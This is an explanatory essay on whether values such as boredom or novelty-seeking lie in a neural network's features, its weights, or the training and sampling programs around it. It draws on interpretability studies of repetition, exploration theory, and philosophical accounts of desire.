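# Values built into learning dynamics rather than represented as concepts, and what interpretability can find

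## What does it mean for a value to lie in how a system learns or runs?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network while it computes an answer. Researchers who want to know what such a system values usually search its internal activity for a pattern that represents the thing valued, as one might search a brain for the cells that respond to food. But a system might also consistently favour some outcomes because of how it learned, or because of the program that runs it, without containing anything that represents those outcomes. This search would miss such values, for which boredom and curiosity are the usual candidates.

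### The parts of an AI system

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the current text. The text is split into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*. The network outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A small separate program, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

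A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as a topic, a language or a repeated phrase. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) borrow a looser definition in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, where a feature is anything that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. Real networks have too few neurons for this, so researchers train a second network to separate the features. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a family of Chinese models in *Qwen-Scope*. For one mid-sized model, they broke down the 4,096 activations at each layer using a dictionary of about 65,000 features, with no more than 50 or 100 active on any one token.

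A system's policy maps what the system observes to what it does. In a language model, the policy is the trained network. A reward is a number that scores a piece of behaviour. The training loop generates behaviour, scores it and updates the weights so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. After training, the weights remain, but the reward and the loop are no longer used.

The agent loop is the program that runs the trained model repeatedly. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop used by OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If the reply is a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Once the history passes a certain length, the program replaces it with a shorter version. The program therefore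 partly determines what information the model has about its own past.

### Fat, sugar and boredom

An appetite for fat is a good example of a specific want, and it depends on cells that an experimenter can identify and silence. Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, gave mice a choice between a fat emulsion and an artificial sweetener. The mice preferred the sweetener at first, but by 48 hours they drank almost nothing but the fat. Of more than 1,800 nerve cells that carry signals from the gut, about 8 per cent responded to both sugar and fat, and another 8 per cent to fat alone. When the researchers silenced the brainstem cells that respond to fat, the preference never formed, although the mice were still immediately attracted to fat.

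Boredom has no specific object, as a desire for fat or sugar does. A person can tire of a card game, a lecture or a job, which have little in common except that each has stopped offering anything new. So while wanting fat or sugar may be a specific goal stored in a mind, boredom may be a property of how the whole mind runs, similar to a rule against unproductive repetition.

The contrast is not quite that sharp. Half of the responsive cells in the mice were general nutrient sensors, which also responded to amino acids. And a mechanism that responds to many things can still be in one place. Boredom could respond to everything and depend on a single circuit, just as one smoke alarm can respond to a fire anywhere in the house.

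### Four places where a value could lie

The familiar place to look for a value is in a feature that represents the thing valued. A feature for sugar, for example, would be active when the system expected sugar and would guide its choices, so weakening the feature would make the system pursue sugar less.

A control signal, by contrast, regulates a behaviour without being a concept of that behaviour. One example would be a running estimate of how much the system is learning. When the estimate fell, the system would move on from what it was doing, whether that was chess or stamp collecting, but the estimate would not represent either activity. Either the network or the program around it could compute such an estimate.

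Language models already contain a regulator of roughly this type, although it controls confidence, which is not a value. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models. These neurons write activity in directions that have almost no direct effect on the word scores. But the network rescales its activity just before the output, so the added activity shrinks all the scores together, without favouring any word. If there were only two possible words, with scores of 3.0 and 2.0, halving both scores would keep the same word in the lead but cut its probability from 73 to 62 per cent. On repeated text, the neurons lower the model's confidence in this way, which guards against confident errors.

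A value could also be a disposition in the weights that no feature represents. In the same way, a right-handed person reaches for a cup with the right hand without thinking about being right-handed. In a network, many weights would each have a small effect, together making the favoured kind of action win out in each situation separately, and no single quantity would explain the preference.

The value could also lie outside the weights, in the training loop or the agent loop. A training loop that gives extra reward for unfamiliar situations favours novelty whatever the current network is like. So does an agent loop that blocks the same command from running three times.

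### A worked example: the repetition penalty

The sampler belongs to the program outside the weights, and it supplies the simplest case. Language models tend to fall into loops, and *LZ Penalty* (2025) counts a frequency or repetition penalty among the parts of the industry-standard sampler. OpenAI's frequency penalty works by subtraction:

new score = network's score − (earlier uses of the word × penalty)

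Suppose that a network can output only two words, A and B. It gives A a score of 3.0 and B a score of 2.0, the penalty is 0.5, and B has not yet appeared.

| Earlier uses of A | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 38% |

After two uses of A the scores tie, and after three B scores higher. A sampler that always took the higher score, and gave ties to A, would write A three times, then B, and then keep alternating between the two. The network's own scores stay the same throughout the example, with A a full point ahead. The variety comes from the sampler, which counts the uses and subtracts the penalty. A real network processes the growing text at every step, so its scores would shift, and it may well represent the repetition, but the penalty works even if it doesn't.

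The program that calls the model chooses the penalty. OpenAI suggests 0.1 to 1 for a modest effect, warns that raising it as high as 2 can noticeably degrade the text, and adds that negative values make repetition more likely. With a penalty of −0.5, the score of A would rise from 3.0 to 3.5 to 4.0 as it recurred, so the same weights would produce a system that favors repetition instead of avoiding it.

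Such a rule can also be fairly selective. The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) ignores single repeated words and penalises a token only if it would extend a repeat of an earlier passage. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. With settings chosen for simplicity, it is 1 point for a match of two tokens, 2 for three, 4 for four and 8 for five. Matching stops at boundaries such as newlines and quotation marks, so formatting can repeat freely. To an outside observer, the system would seem to accept repeated words but avoid repeated sentences.

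### The same behaviour from inside the network

A network could penalize repetition itself. One feature could grow each time a word recurs, and later layers could use it to lower the word's score by 0.5 per recurrence. The text could match, word for word, what the sampler's penalty produces. An experimenter could tell the two apart by damping the feature, which would bring the repetition back without any change to the sampler.

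Networks have features for repetition, but the ones found in two studies make repetition more likely. Deng and colleagues studied answers that had fallen into endless loops, comparing the network's activity on a token's first and last appearances. The activity of certain features rose sharply as the loop set in. Amplifying these features made normal answers loop, and suppressing them made loops rarer. The same features were active when a user asked the model to repeat a question. Yao and colleagues got similar results in three other models. In the largest, on questions that ask for lists, turning up every repetition feature at one layer raised a repetition score from 0.28 to 0.62, and turning them down lowered it to 0.19. A feature can evidently represent repetition without encoding an aversion to it. Any aversion would depend on how the rest of the network uses the feature.

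A closer counterpart to the sampler's penalty is a single attention head, a component that carries information forward from earlier in the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's output. The head doesn't count repetitions, and it acts only on words that the network is about to repeat. It matches each predicted word with its own earlier appearance, so the explanation doesn't need a general quantity for repetition. That makes the mechanism more like a disposition in the weights than a feature, though it is concentrated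 enough in one head for researchers to find.

A network might be trained with a bonus for novelty, a form of intrinsic reward, that is later removed. While the bonus is in place, varied behaviour scores well, so training changes the weights to produce more of it. Those changes remain after the bonus is removed, even though the finished network may have no feature for novelty and no program around it is still measuring novelty.

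Deng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with repetition instead of novelty. During training, they amplified the repetition features to push one answer to each question towards a loop, so that the reward would penalize it. Looping answers became very rare in models of three sizes, while ordinary training reduced them only modestly. The finished models avoid loops without this intervention. The researchers measured only how often the models looped, so the result doesn't show whether the new avoidance depends on the repetition features.

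### What the location decides

Two systems can behave alike and still part ways when someone freezes the weights, copies them or runs them in another program.

| Where the value lies | Once the weights freeze | Once the weights move to another program | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Stays | Stays | Activations, with probes and steering |
| Control signal in the network | Stays, unless it tracks changes in the weights | Stays | Activations, including their indirect effects |
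| Disposition in the weights | Stays | Stays | Behaviour, and comparisons between versions of the weights |
| Training loop | Ends, but leaves its mark on the weights | Only the mark moves | Training code and rewards |
| Agent loop or sampler | Stays | Goes, unless the new program has the same rule | Program code and settings |

Experimenters can transfer part of a disposition from one version of a model to another by copying weights. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested models at different points in training on sentences like "Mary and John go to the store, and John gives a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the models prefer the name that has occurred twice. At its lowest, one small model picked the right name in only 32 percent of cases, even though its general text prediction was still improving. An attention head that makes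 the repeated name less likely develops later. Transplanting that head's finished weights into early versions of three models recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that full training would bring. The rest must depend on other parts of the network, or on how well those parts work with the head.

A value in the weights still depends on its inputs, even though it is listed in the table as one that "stays." If an agent loop like the one Bolin describes condenses a long history into a summary that omits the agent's nine attempts at the same thing, a repetition feature has nothing to respond to.

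A sampler rule can become stronger or weaker in the move even if the new program has the same rule at the same setting. One common penalty divides a used word's score by a fixed factor if the score is positive and multiplies it by that factor if the score is negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.1 to 1.3 as the typical range for the factor. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training does not fix where zero falls. With the earlier scores of 3.0 and 2.0 and a factor of 1.2, one use of A lowers its score to 2.5 and its lead to 0.5. A second model with scores of −1.0 and −2.0 would behave identically without the penalty, but with it, A drops only to −1.2 and keeps a lead of 0.8. The subtractive penalty does not have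 this problem, since it takes away the same 0.5 wherever zero falls.

Where a value lies also determines which tools could find it. Stolfo and colleagues note that a standard method, which measures how much each component adds directly to the scores, would have missed the entropy neurons, because nearly all of their effect passes through the rescaling step. A better method can still detect that effect within the network. But the sampler's 0.5 is in neither the weights nor the activations, so to find it an investigator has to read the settings that the calling program sends with the prompt.

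## Is boredom a goal, a reward signal or a by-product of efficient learning?

The debate over what kind of thing boredom is began with two essays about what the future would lose without it, published in January 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness among a few human qualities, and argues that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. *Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except boredom, and that might find one superb experience and replay it forever.

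Yudkowsky had a selective kind of boredom in mind. People don't tire of breathing, but they would tire of playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the pixels changed shade slightly each time. Roughly, an activity is novel while people can still learn something from it. He exempted low-level activities that support everything else, such as breathing, and very general ones, such as thinking, and applied the demand for novelty to those in between. He offered this as an account of how boredom ought to work in the long run, and guessed that the brain's actual circuitry is cruder, tied to predictability, repetition and effort.

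### Two levers

One could object that any intelligent agent would need boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. Yudkowsky answers with the mathematics of exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best one found). The standard model is a gambler facing two levers with unknown payouts. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces this model to a 1933 paper by a Yale biostatistician. Allied analysts in the Second World War found the problem very hard.

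An easy version shows the main result. Lever A always pays 6 coins. Lever B pays either 10 coins every time or nothing every time, and the chance that it is the good kind is one in five. With N pulls left, the expected totals are:

never trying B: 6N

trying B once, then keeping the better lever: 0.2 × 10N + 0.8 × 6(N − 1) = 6.8N − 4.8

Trying B is worthwhile only if more than six pulls are left. With 100 left, the curious gambler expects 675.2 coins and the incurious one 600. With five left, they expect 29.2 and 30. One pull reveals everything about B. After that, the ideal gambler pulls the better lever until the end, because pulling the other one again would cost coins and reveal nothing new.

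Learning takes longer when the levers are noisy, but the result is the same. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. The best policy is always to pull the better lever. Suppose a gambler knows these payout rates but not which lever is which. Each payout doubles the odds that the lever being pulled is the better one, and each failure halves them. If the odds start even, they reach 32 to 1 once the lever has produced five more payouts than failures.

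The ideal learner doesn't always end up with the best option, though. If the gambler values each coin at a fixed fraction of a coin won one pull earlier, trying B in the first example is worthwhile only if that fraction is above five-sixths. A less patient gambler stays with A forever and never learns what B would have paid. Jacko points out more generally that an optimal learner who discounts the future may never discover which lever is better.

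Yudkowsky applied this to an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. It would devote many resources to research at first, then fewer as the returns diminished, and finally use the most efficient known method over and over. Human boredom, by contrast, keeps people seeking a little novelty even when they have nothing more to gain from it. Yudkowsky thought that evolution had favoured exploring because it was useful, and had built it into people as something they want for its own sake. In his terms, an instrumental value had become a terminal one.

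The result depends on the levers staying the same. If B's payout could change, or if rivals kept altering the game, the gambler would have a reason to go back and check. Cohen and colleagues studied agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything unless near-perfect rewards are always available. In the designs they review, exploration still becomes rarer, because there is only a finite amount to learn. An agent that tries everything will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, and a capable agent would lose many other abilities along with that one. So an agent in a changing or dangerous world may not settle down for good, but those conditions don't give it a steady human appetite for variety.

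### How much novelty do people want?

In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky was describing human boredom. He pointed to the many people who are content to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. They may want a new car every year and a promotion every two, but for status rather than for anything they expect to learn.

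Other readers replied that the same people vary their meals and films, and would find a truly static life unbearable. Some mentioned players who enjoy one racing game thousands of times. These players may not mind repetition, or they may notice differences that a casual player would miss.

Hanson's objection weakens the claim about how much novelty people need more than the claim that they need some. It also makes drives harder to infer from behaviour. A man who changes his car every year could be bored with the old one or competing with his neighbours, and his purchases alone would not show which.

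### A rule for the whole system

According to a later account, which arose from the question of what AI successors to humanity might want, boredom does not belong on a list of values beside the taste of fat. The argument starts from classical decision theory, in which each outcome gets a number and a rational agent picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. Suppose someone misses summer in winter and winter in summer. In a table with one entry for each season, either summer or winter has to rank higher all year round. On a naive reading of the table, this person is irrational and could be charged forever for swapping seasons back and forth.

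The standard way to account for boredom in utility theory is to let the value of an outcome depend on what came before it, so that "winter after summer" and "winter after winter" get separate values. This works, so boredom doesn't refute utility theory. But a table of these values would be enormous. With 20 songs and ten plays, there are about 10 trillion possible playlists, each needing its own entry. No brain stores such a table, but a short rule that lowers a song's value each time it recurs would generate all the entries.

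On this account, the useful question is what mechanism generates the preferences. A preference for fat might come from a sensor wired to a reward, much like the cells that Li and colleagues silenced in mice. Boredom would be more like a rule. It could be part of the objective the system learns from, or an intervention by the program that runs the system. It would be defined by a property of the whole system, such as its entropy rate (roughly, how unpredictable its experience is) or its learning rate (here, how fast its predictions are improving).

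These two measures can give different results. Suppose the background of the Mario level takes one of 256 shades at random on every play. Every play then brings 8 bits of entropy, but once the player knows the shades are random, there is nothing left to learn from them. A drive for entropy could keep the player at the game indefinitely, while a drive for learning would lead the player to stop. Only the drive for learning matches the boredom that Yudkowsky wanted to preserve.

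Language models can fall into loops in which each repetition makes another more likely. On this account, an agent that has to work for hours needs something to break such loops, and boredom does so on many timescales, from a repeated word to a repeated year. It can also be seen as a mechanism that increases exploration when learning slows down. Because any working agent would need something similar, one proponent put the chance that AI successors would have a form of boredom worth valuing at roughly 90 per cent. The remainder allows for forms that humans would not value.

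The argument from loop prevention to boredom is weaker than that figure suggests. Agents need loop prevention to stop repetition that gets nowhere. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker isn't stuck, since every repetition makes another paperclip. An AI built to mine gold would soon abandon unprofitable research, but it need never tire of digging. Capable agents will very likely have some defence against useless repetition, but they would dislike successful repetition only if something else pushed them that way, such as training that rewards learning for its own sake.

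### A term in the brain's reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, treats boredom as a reward signal. His wider theory, which Adam Marblestone sets out in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts out knowing very little. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has largely hardwired it. It sends the reward signals that train the rest of the brain. Some are for food and warmth, and others are for play and exploration, which bring no immediate benefit but build skills for later.

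The steering subsystem can't recognise learned concepts such as "colleague" or "tedious meeting". Byrnes therefore proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to use the cortex's activity to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Through these circuits, an abstract thought can come to trigger an old, simple signal.

Byrnes thinks boredom is unpleasant in itself, a negative reward that belongs to the curiosity drive. Its usefulness explains why it evolved, but a bored person gets up and leaves because boredom is unpleasant. Fear of heights similarly saves lives, yet a person would still have it after growing up somewhere with nothing to fall from. Byrnes also expects the curiosity drive to matter less with age. If he were designing a capable humanlike AI, he would include boredom during its "childhood" and let it fade to nothing as the system learned more flexible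 ways to decide what was worth exploring.

In songbirds, a reward can depend on a comparison made inside the brain. Marblestone recounts that dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to how closely a note matches a remembered song, and that these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Byrnes's proposed penalty for having stopped learning would also depend on an internal comparison, which makes it plausible. However, the songbird circuit measures accuracy rather than whether learning has stopped, and Marblestone accepts that much of the theory still needs detail and testing.

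### A means to other ends

Others think that boredom needs no reward of its own. The online essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult* rejects boredom as an example of a basic human value because it is high-level and serves other values, and suggests pain avoidance as a better example. Someone who gets bored looks for alternatives, and may find better work, new friends or a way to impress people. If so, an AI without boredom would be bad at open-ended tasks and therefore less of a threat.

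This disagreement with Byrnes is partly about timescale. Both sides accept that boredom is useful, but they differ on whether the bored person is pursuing that benefit, even unconsciously, or simply escaping an unpleasant signal.

Experiments on artificial agents show that exploration, at least, can appear without a reward for it. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to play a game with three levers, rewarding it only for payouts. The odds stayed fixed for an average of 30 rounds before changing. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for a standard method with exploration built in.

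In one version, the researchers trained the agent to value only the immediate payout, so it had no incentive to explore for later gain. It still varied its choices at first and became more consistent with experience. They suggest that the agent behaves as if it randomly guesses which lever is best and acts on that guess. The guesses vary when it has little evidence and converge as it gathers more. If that is right, exploration is a by-product of learning under uncertainty, not the result of a reward for novelty or a plan to gather information. In a harder task, crossing a grid to find a goal, ignoring later rounds cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so foresight seems to help there.

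Rentschler and Roberts also report that exploration vanishes when the odds change after every round, but their evidence, a drop in the agent's score to about zero, doesn't show this. When nothing learned in one round helps in the next, an agent that explores constantly would still do no better than chance, and the standard method also scored about zero. The agent's changing choices are better evidence about exploration, but the agent was trained on random play, so it had already seen plenty of exploration before it produced any. Its choices also became less varied as it learned, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

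### Does every capable mind become curious?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that a capable AI would have to investigate things, but deny that it would need to enjoy doing so. It could instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much knowing more would improve its decisions.

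Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could make unexpected discoveries without feeling curiosity. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of soil for no reason and find treasure. A mind without curiosity could notice from past cases that such digging sometimes turns up something valuable. It could then adopt a policy of investigating every strange noise, and odd patches of soil when that took little effort. They compare adding a feeling of delight to giving a driver a thrill from opening car doors. The driver would get no better at shopping and might stay in the car park opening doors.

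Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate boredom with an AI that loves cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It uses up one galaxy over a million years of trying recipes, never repeating one. When the improvements become negligible, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found. This is the lever problem on a larger scale, and they say the example works only if the AI's preferences don't already include a penalty for boredom.

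Recent theory supports their distinction between a curiosity drive and efficient investigation. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) tested several standard intrinsic rewards in a single simple environment, including rewards for rarely visited situations, for prediction errors and for information gained. For each reward, they found behaviour that earned the maximum even though better exploration was possible, meaning that another way of acting would have taught the agent at least as much about every alternative and more about some. They also identified conditions under which such rewards do lead to the best exploration. So an agent with a curiosity reward can investigate inefficiently, and an AI that cared only about results would have some reason to replace the drive with something better.

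Real AI systems may still have such drives. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop instincts about what to investigate, and that language models may acquire terminal values from habits that were once only useful. They think the results would be unlikely to match human curiosity. Their account and the one based on loops both allow for AI systems with untidy drives towards novelty. The dispute is over how likely those drives are to resemble the one that people value.

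### A concept learned through language

One further account places human values mainly in language. The cortex learns a model of the world, much of it from speech and text, in which words such as "fairness" and "adventure" are linked by association. People use these concepts to guide their plans. Innate drives, such as those for food and warmth, make some concepts pleasant or unpleasant, but the link is loose, so argument or a change of culture can alter what a person values.

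This account separates the feeling of boredom from the ideal of a varied life. A child can be restless in a waiting room without any concept of novelty, but an adult who believes that a repetitive life is wasted does have a concept, probably learned from other people. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly distinguish the impulse to investigate from the human habit of approving of that impulse. The future that Yudkowsky feared would violate the ideal of a varied life, regardless of what produces the feeling of boredom.

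### What each account implies about the inside

None of these accounts began as a prediction about what interpretability would find, but each has implications for it.

| Account of boredom | What an observer should find | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal (Byrnes) | A dedicated source of negative reward, and learned activity that predicts it | Silencing that source, which should affect boredom with everything |
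| Rule for the whole system | Perhaps no feature for novelty, but an objective or a control signal that tracks entropy or learning | Changing the objective, or the program around the model |
| Means to other ends, including the value of information | Estimates of what exploring would bring, which change with the current goal | Making new information useless |
| By-product of uncertainty | Varied choices when evidence is thin, with no separate drive | Giving the system enough evidence |
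| Concept learned through language | Features for ideas such as monotony and adventure, linked to approval or disapproval | Steering those features, or changing what the system reads |

The rows can overlap. A person's brain could have a dedicated circuit that responds to slow learning, which would make boredom both a reward signal and a rule for the whole system. The same person could also have opinions about boredom. A feature for monotony, like the ones for repetition, doesn't necessarily encode an aversion to it.

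A reward signal is easiest to distinguish from a means to an end. An experimenter could train an agent where exploring is useful, then move it somewhere that nothing it learns will ever be useful, and give it time to discover this. An agent that explores only for what it can gain should then stop. One with a lasting reward for novelty should continue, just as people still enjoy sex when they use contraception, a comparison Yudkowsky made. A trained habit might also keep the agent exploring, at least for a while, so the experimenter would still have to examine the agent's internals to tell a habit from a reward.

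## Can something be a value if nothing in the system represents it?

In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that the designer of a chess program had complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program represented many other things explicitly, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett called the habit an emergent property of the processes that the engineers had built.

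The designer attributed a belief to the chess program, but attributing a desire to get its queen out early would have predicted the same moves. If the program's habit counts as wanting something, a mind could also want novelty without representing novelty.

### Where the queen habit could lie

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked what would have to happen inside such a program. He first set aside a case he found boring, in which the code contains a general rule to bring out the highest-rated piece, and the running program then generates the goal of moving the queen. Someone reading the code could miss this goal, but it would be in memory during a game.

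Cummins then imagined programs that never form the goal. One considers its pieces in order of rank, lowest first, and moves on to a higher piece only if no lower one has an acceptable move. This should hold the queen back, unless the programmer has tuned the scoring to favour aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening. The program then repeatedly finds no acceptable move for its lower pieces, so the order of its steps leads it to the queen far too soon.

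Another program uses poor tactics to fight for the centre of the board, and strong opponents reply in ways that leave only the program's queen able to protect its knights. Cummins thought the goal in this case is really the opponent's.

The program might even contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and carry it out. Cummins denied that such a program believes it should move its queen early, and attributed that belief to the programmer. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can reason from them, but it can't use the instruction as a premise or weigh evidence against it. Cummins compared the program to a rubber band, which stretches under tension without representing any rule about stretching.

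A sampler's repetition penalty is an instruction in the same sense. Nothing in the sampler stands for the idea that repetition is bad.

### Tacit states

Dennett later called states like these tacit. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) contrasts tacit representation with explicit and implicit representation. A system represents something explicitly if it stores a symbol for it and uses that symbol. It implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it stores. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A pocket calculator represents arithmetic only tacitly. It answers 4 to 2 + 2 without looking up a rule, because engineers designed its circuits to give correct answers. A calculator that looked up its answers in a stored table would be using explicit representations,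 even if nobody could tell from the display.

Spitzer argues that tacit states are representations. She borrows two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a representation must carry information about something and must have the function of doing so. The calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic, and doing so is their function. The repetition penalty would probably meet both conditions too, but Dennett's queen habit would fail the second because it has no function.

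If Spitzer is right, calling such values unrepresented is misleading. But a tacit representation, as she defines it, is just the structure that gives the system its disposition, so the label doesn't give researchers anything new to look for. They would still want to know whether the system has a separate state for the thing it favours that they could strengthen or weaken.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applies Dennett's idea to neural networks. A chess player choosing a knight move might consult a mental picture of the board, but finding a legal move on the mental board is much the same problem as finding one on the real board. At some point the player must be able to find a legal move without consulting another picture, or the series of inner boards would never end. The essay also discusses AlphaZero,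 a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Some of its judgements about a position can be read from the network, but its preference for one move over another may depend on the search.

One reader of the essay became more inclined to think that the goals of AI agents are tacit too, which would make them much harder to find. But the argument about inner boards establishes only that some abilities rest on no further representation. An agent could still represent its goals explicitly.

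### Values as representations

The strictest opposing view comes from the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) describes the view this way: someone desires a thing only if they have a mental representation that means that thing, and that representation plays the role in their thinking that desires typically play. On this view, Dennett's chess program would have no desire about its queen. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed reading AI systems' beliefs and desires from the inside, which would be easier if the systems worked this way.

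The hypothesis allows for some beliefs that nobody has put into words. Most people have always believed that lions don't eat with knives and forks, though the thought may never have occurred to them. But they could work it out from other things they know about lions, whereas the queen habit doesn't follow from anything the chess program stores. The hypothesis covers only thoughts that a sentence can express, not experience, so it may not apply to boredom as a feeling.

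*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) defines values as learned concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. Such a concept becomes pleasant or unpleasant to think about, and this feeling encodes the brain's estimate of future reward. Sotala compares this to a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program represented two screens as similar if their expected rewards were similar, even when the screens looked different. The feelings also depend on circumstances. Rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste, but when they are short of salt they want it, even before finding out that they now enjoy it.

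The definition works well for specific values. Someone who has tired of chess presumably feels less pleasure at the thought of a game. It is less clear how the definition applies to whatever made the pleasure fade. Sotala treats curiosity and play as rewarding in themselves, and cites simulations by Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing to improve their fitness for the first half of their lives. The best reward function for these agents rewarded them for learning simple skills during this "childhood", because they needed those skills later. A reward like this would create values, such as a love of particular games, without being a value itself. Boredom could work the same way, and would become a value only in someone who had a concept of monotony and disliked it.

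Sotala proposed the definition for AI systems that would learn what people care about, and called it preliminary. For that purpose, it makes sense to focus on what people like and give less weight to compulsions, in which people can want something without liking it. But someone looking for everything that steers an AI system would need to include compulsions too.

### Desire as a role in learning

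Timothy Schroeder gave reward a more central place. According to Metapsychology's review of his 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, the two widely accepted theories of desire are both flawed, and the three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward. Schroeder took reward to be the essential one. He developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). To desire something, as Pober puts the theory in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward when it arrives. In humans and many other animals, this is a dopamine system. According to a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, neither motivation nor feeling is essential to desire. A football fan could want a team to win without ever doing anything about it, as long as news of a win sets off the learning signal.

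A reward system must register something to treat it as a reward, but a simple detector might be enough. If the brain has a circuit that penalises slow learning, as Byrnes proposes, boredom could be a real aversion even in an animal that can't think about monotony. The repetition penalty would not count as an aversion, because it changes the next word without teaching the system anything. A novelty bonus in a training loop is a better candidate for a desire, because it changes the weights. That desire would belong to the network and the loop together.

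On this view, a language model would lose all its desires when training ends, because its weights stop changing, even though it would go on behaving exactly as before. Pober's revision avoids this by holding that desiring something consists in the reward system predicting that it will be rewarding. A network with frozen weights could still make such predictions. But it may never have made any, because policy-gradient training rewards actions without requiring the network to estimate their value.

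The reward theory also depends on what "reward" means. According to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder argues roughly that the science of reinforcement learning reveals what reward is, and that being rewarded consists in getting something one desires, so the same science should reveal what desire is. The reviewer objects that people ordinarily speak of rewards only when someone deserves one or has knowingly worked for one, and a signal that strengthens connections in the brain need not involve either. In AI training, "reward" is even further from its ordinary sense, and a system doesn't automatically desire whatever its reward measures.

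Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* instead revives the connection between desire and pleasure, analysing a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure when imagining the thing desired. A repetition penalty has no such disposition, but boredom doesn't fit this theory easily either. A bored child who rejects every suggestion may be unable to imagine anything pleasant and still want something to change.

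### Values in the way options are divided

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that values can also lie in how someone divides up the possibilities. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still counts days from sunset.

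Aronowitz argues against a simple reward theory, on which people value whatever they find rewarding to be around or take part in. Masha enjoys her secular life, so on this theory she values it wholeheartedly, and her way of planning lunch is just out of date. Aronowitz thinks the planning is part of what Masha values.

The argument relies on an idea from reinforcement learning. An agent can't evaluate every detail of the world, so it sorts situations into a limited number of states and its possible behaviour into a limited number of actions. Together these make up its state space. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a number Q for every pair of a state s and an action a, and updates it after each action:

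new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives later rewards. The agent can learn values only for the states and actions it distinguishes.

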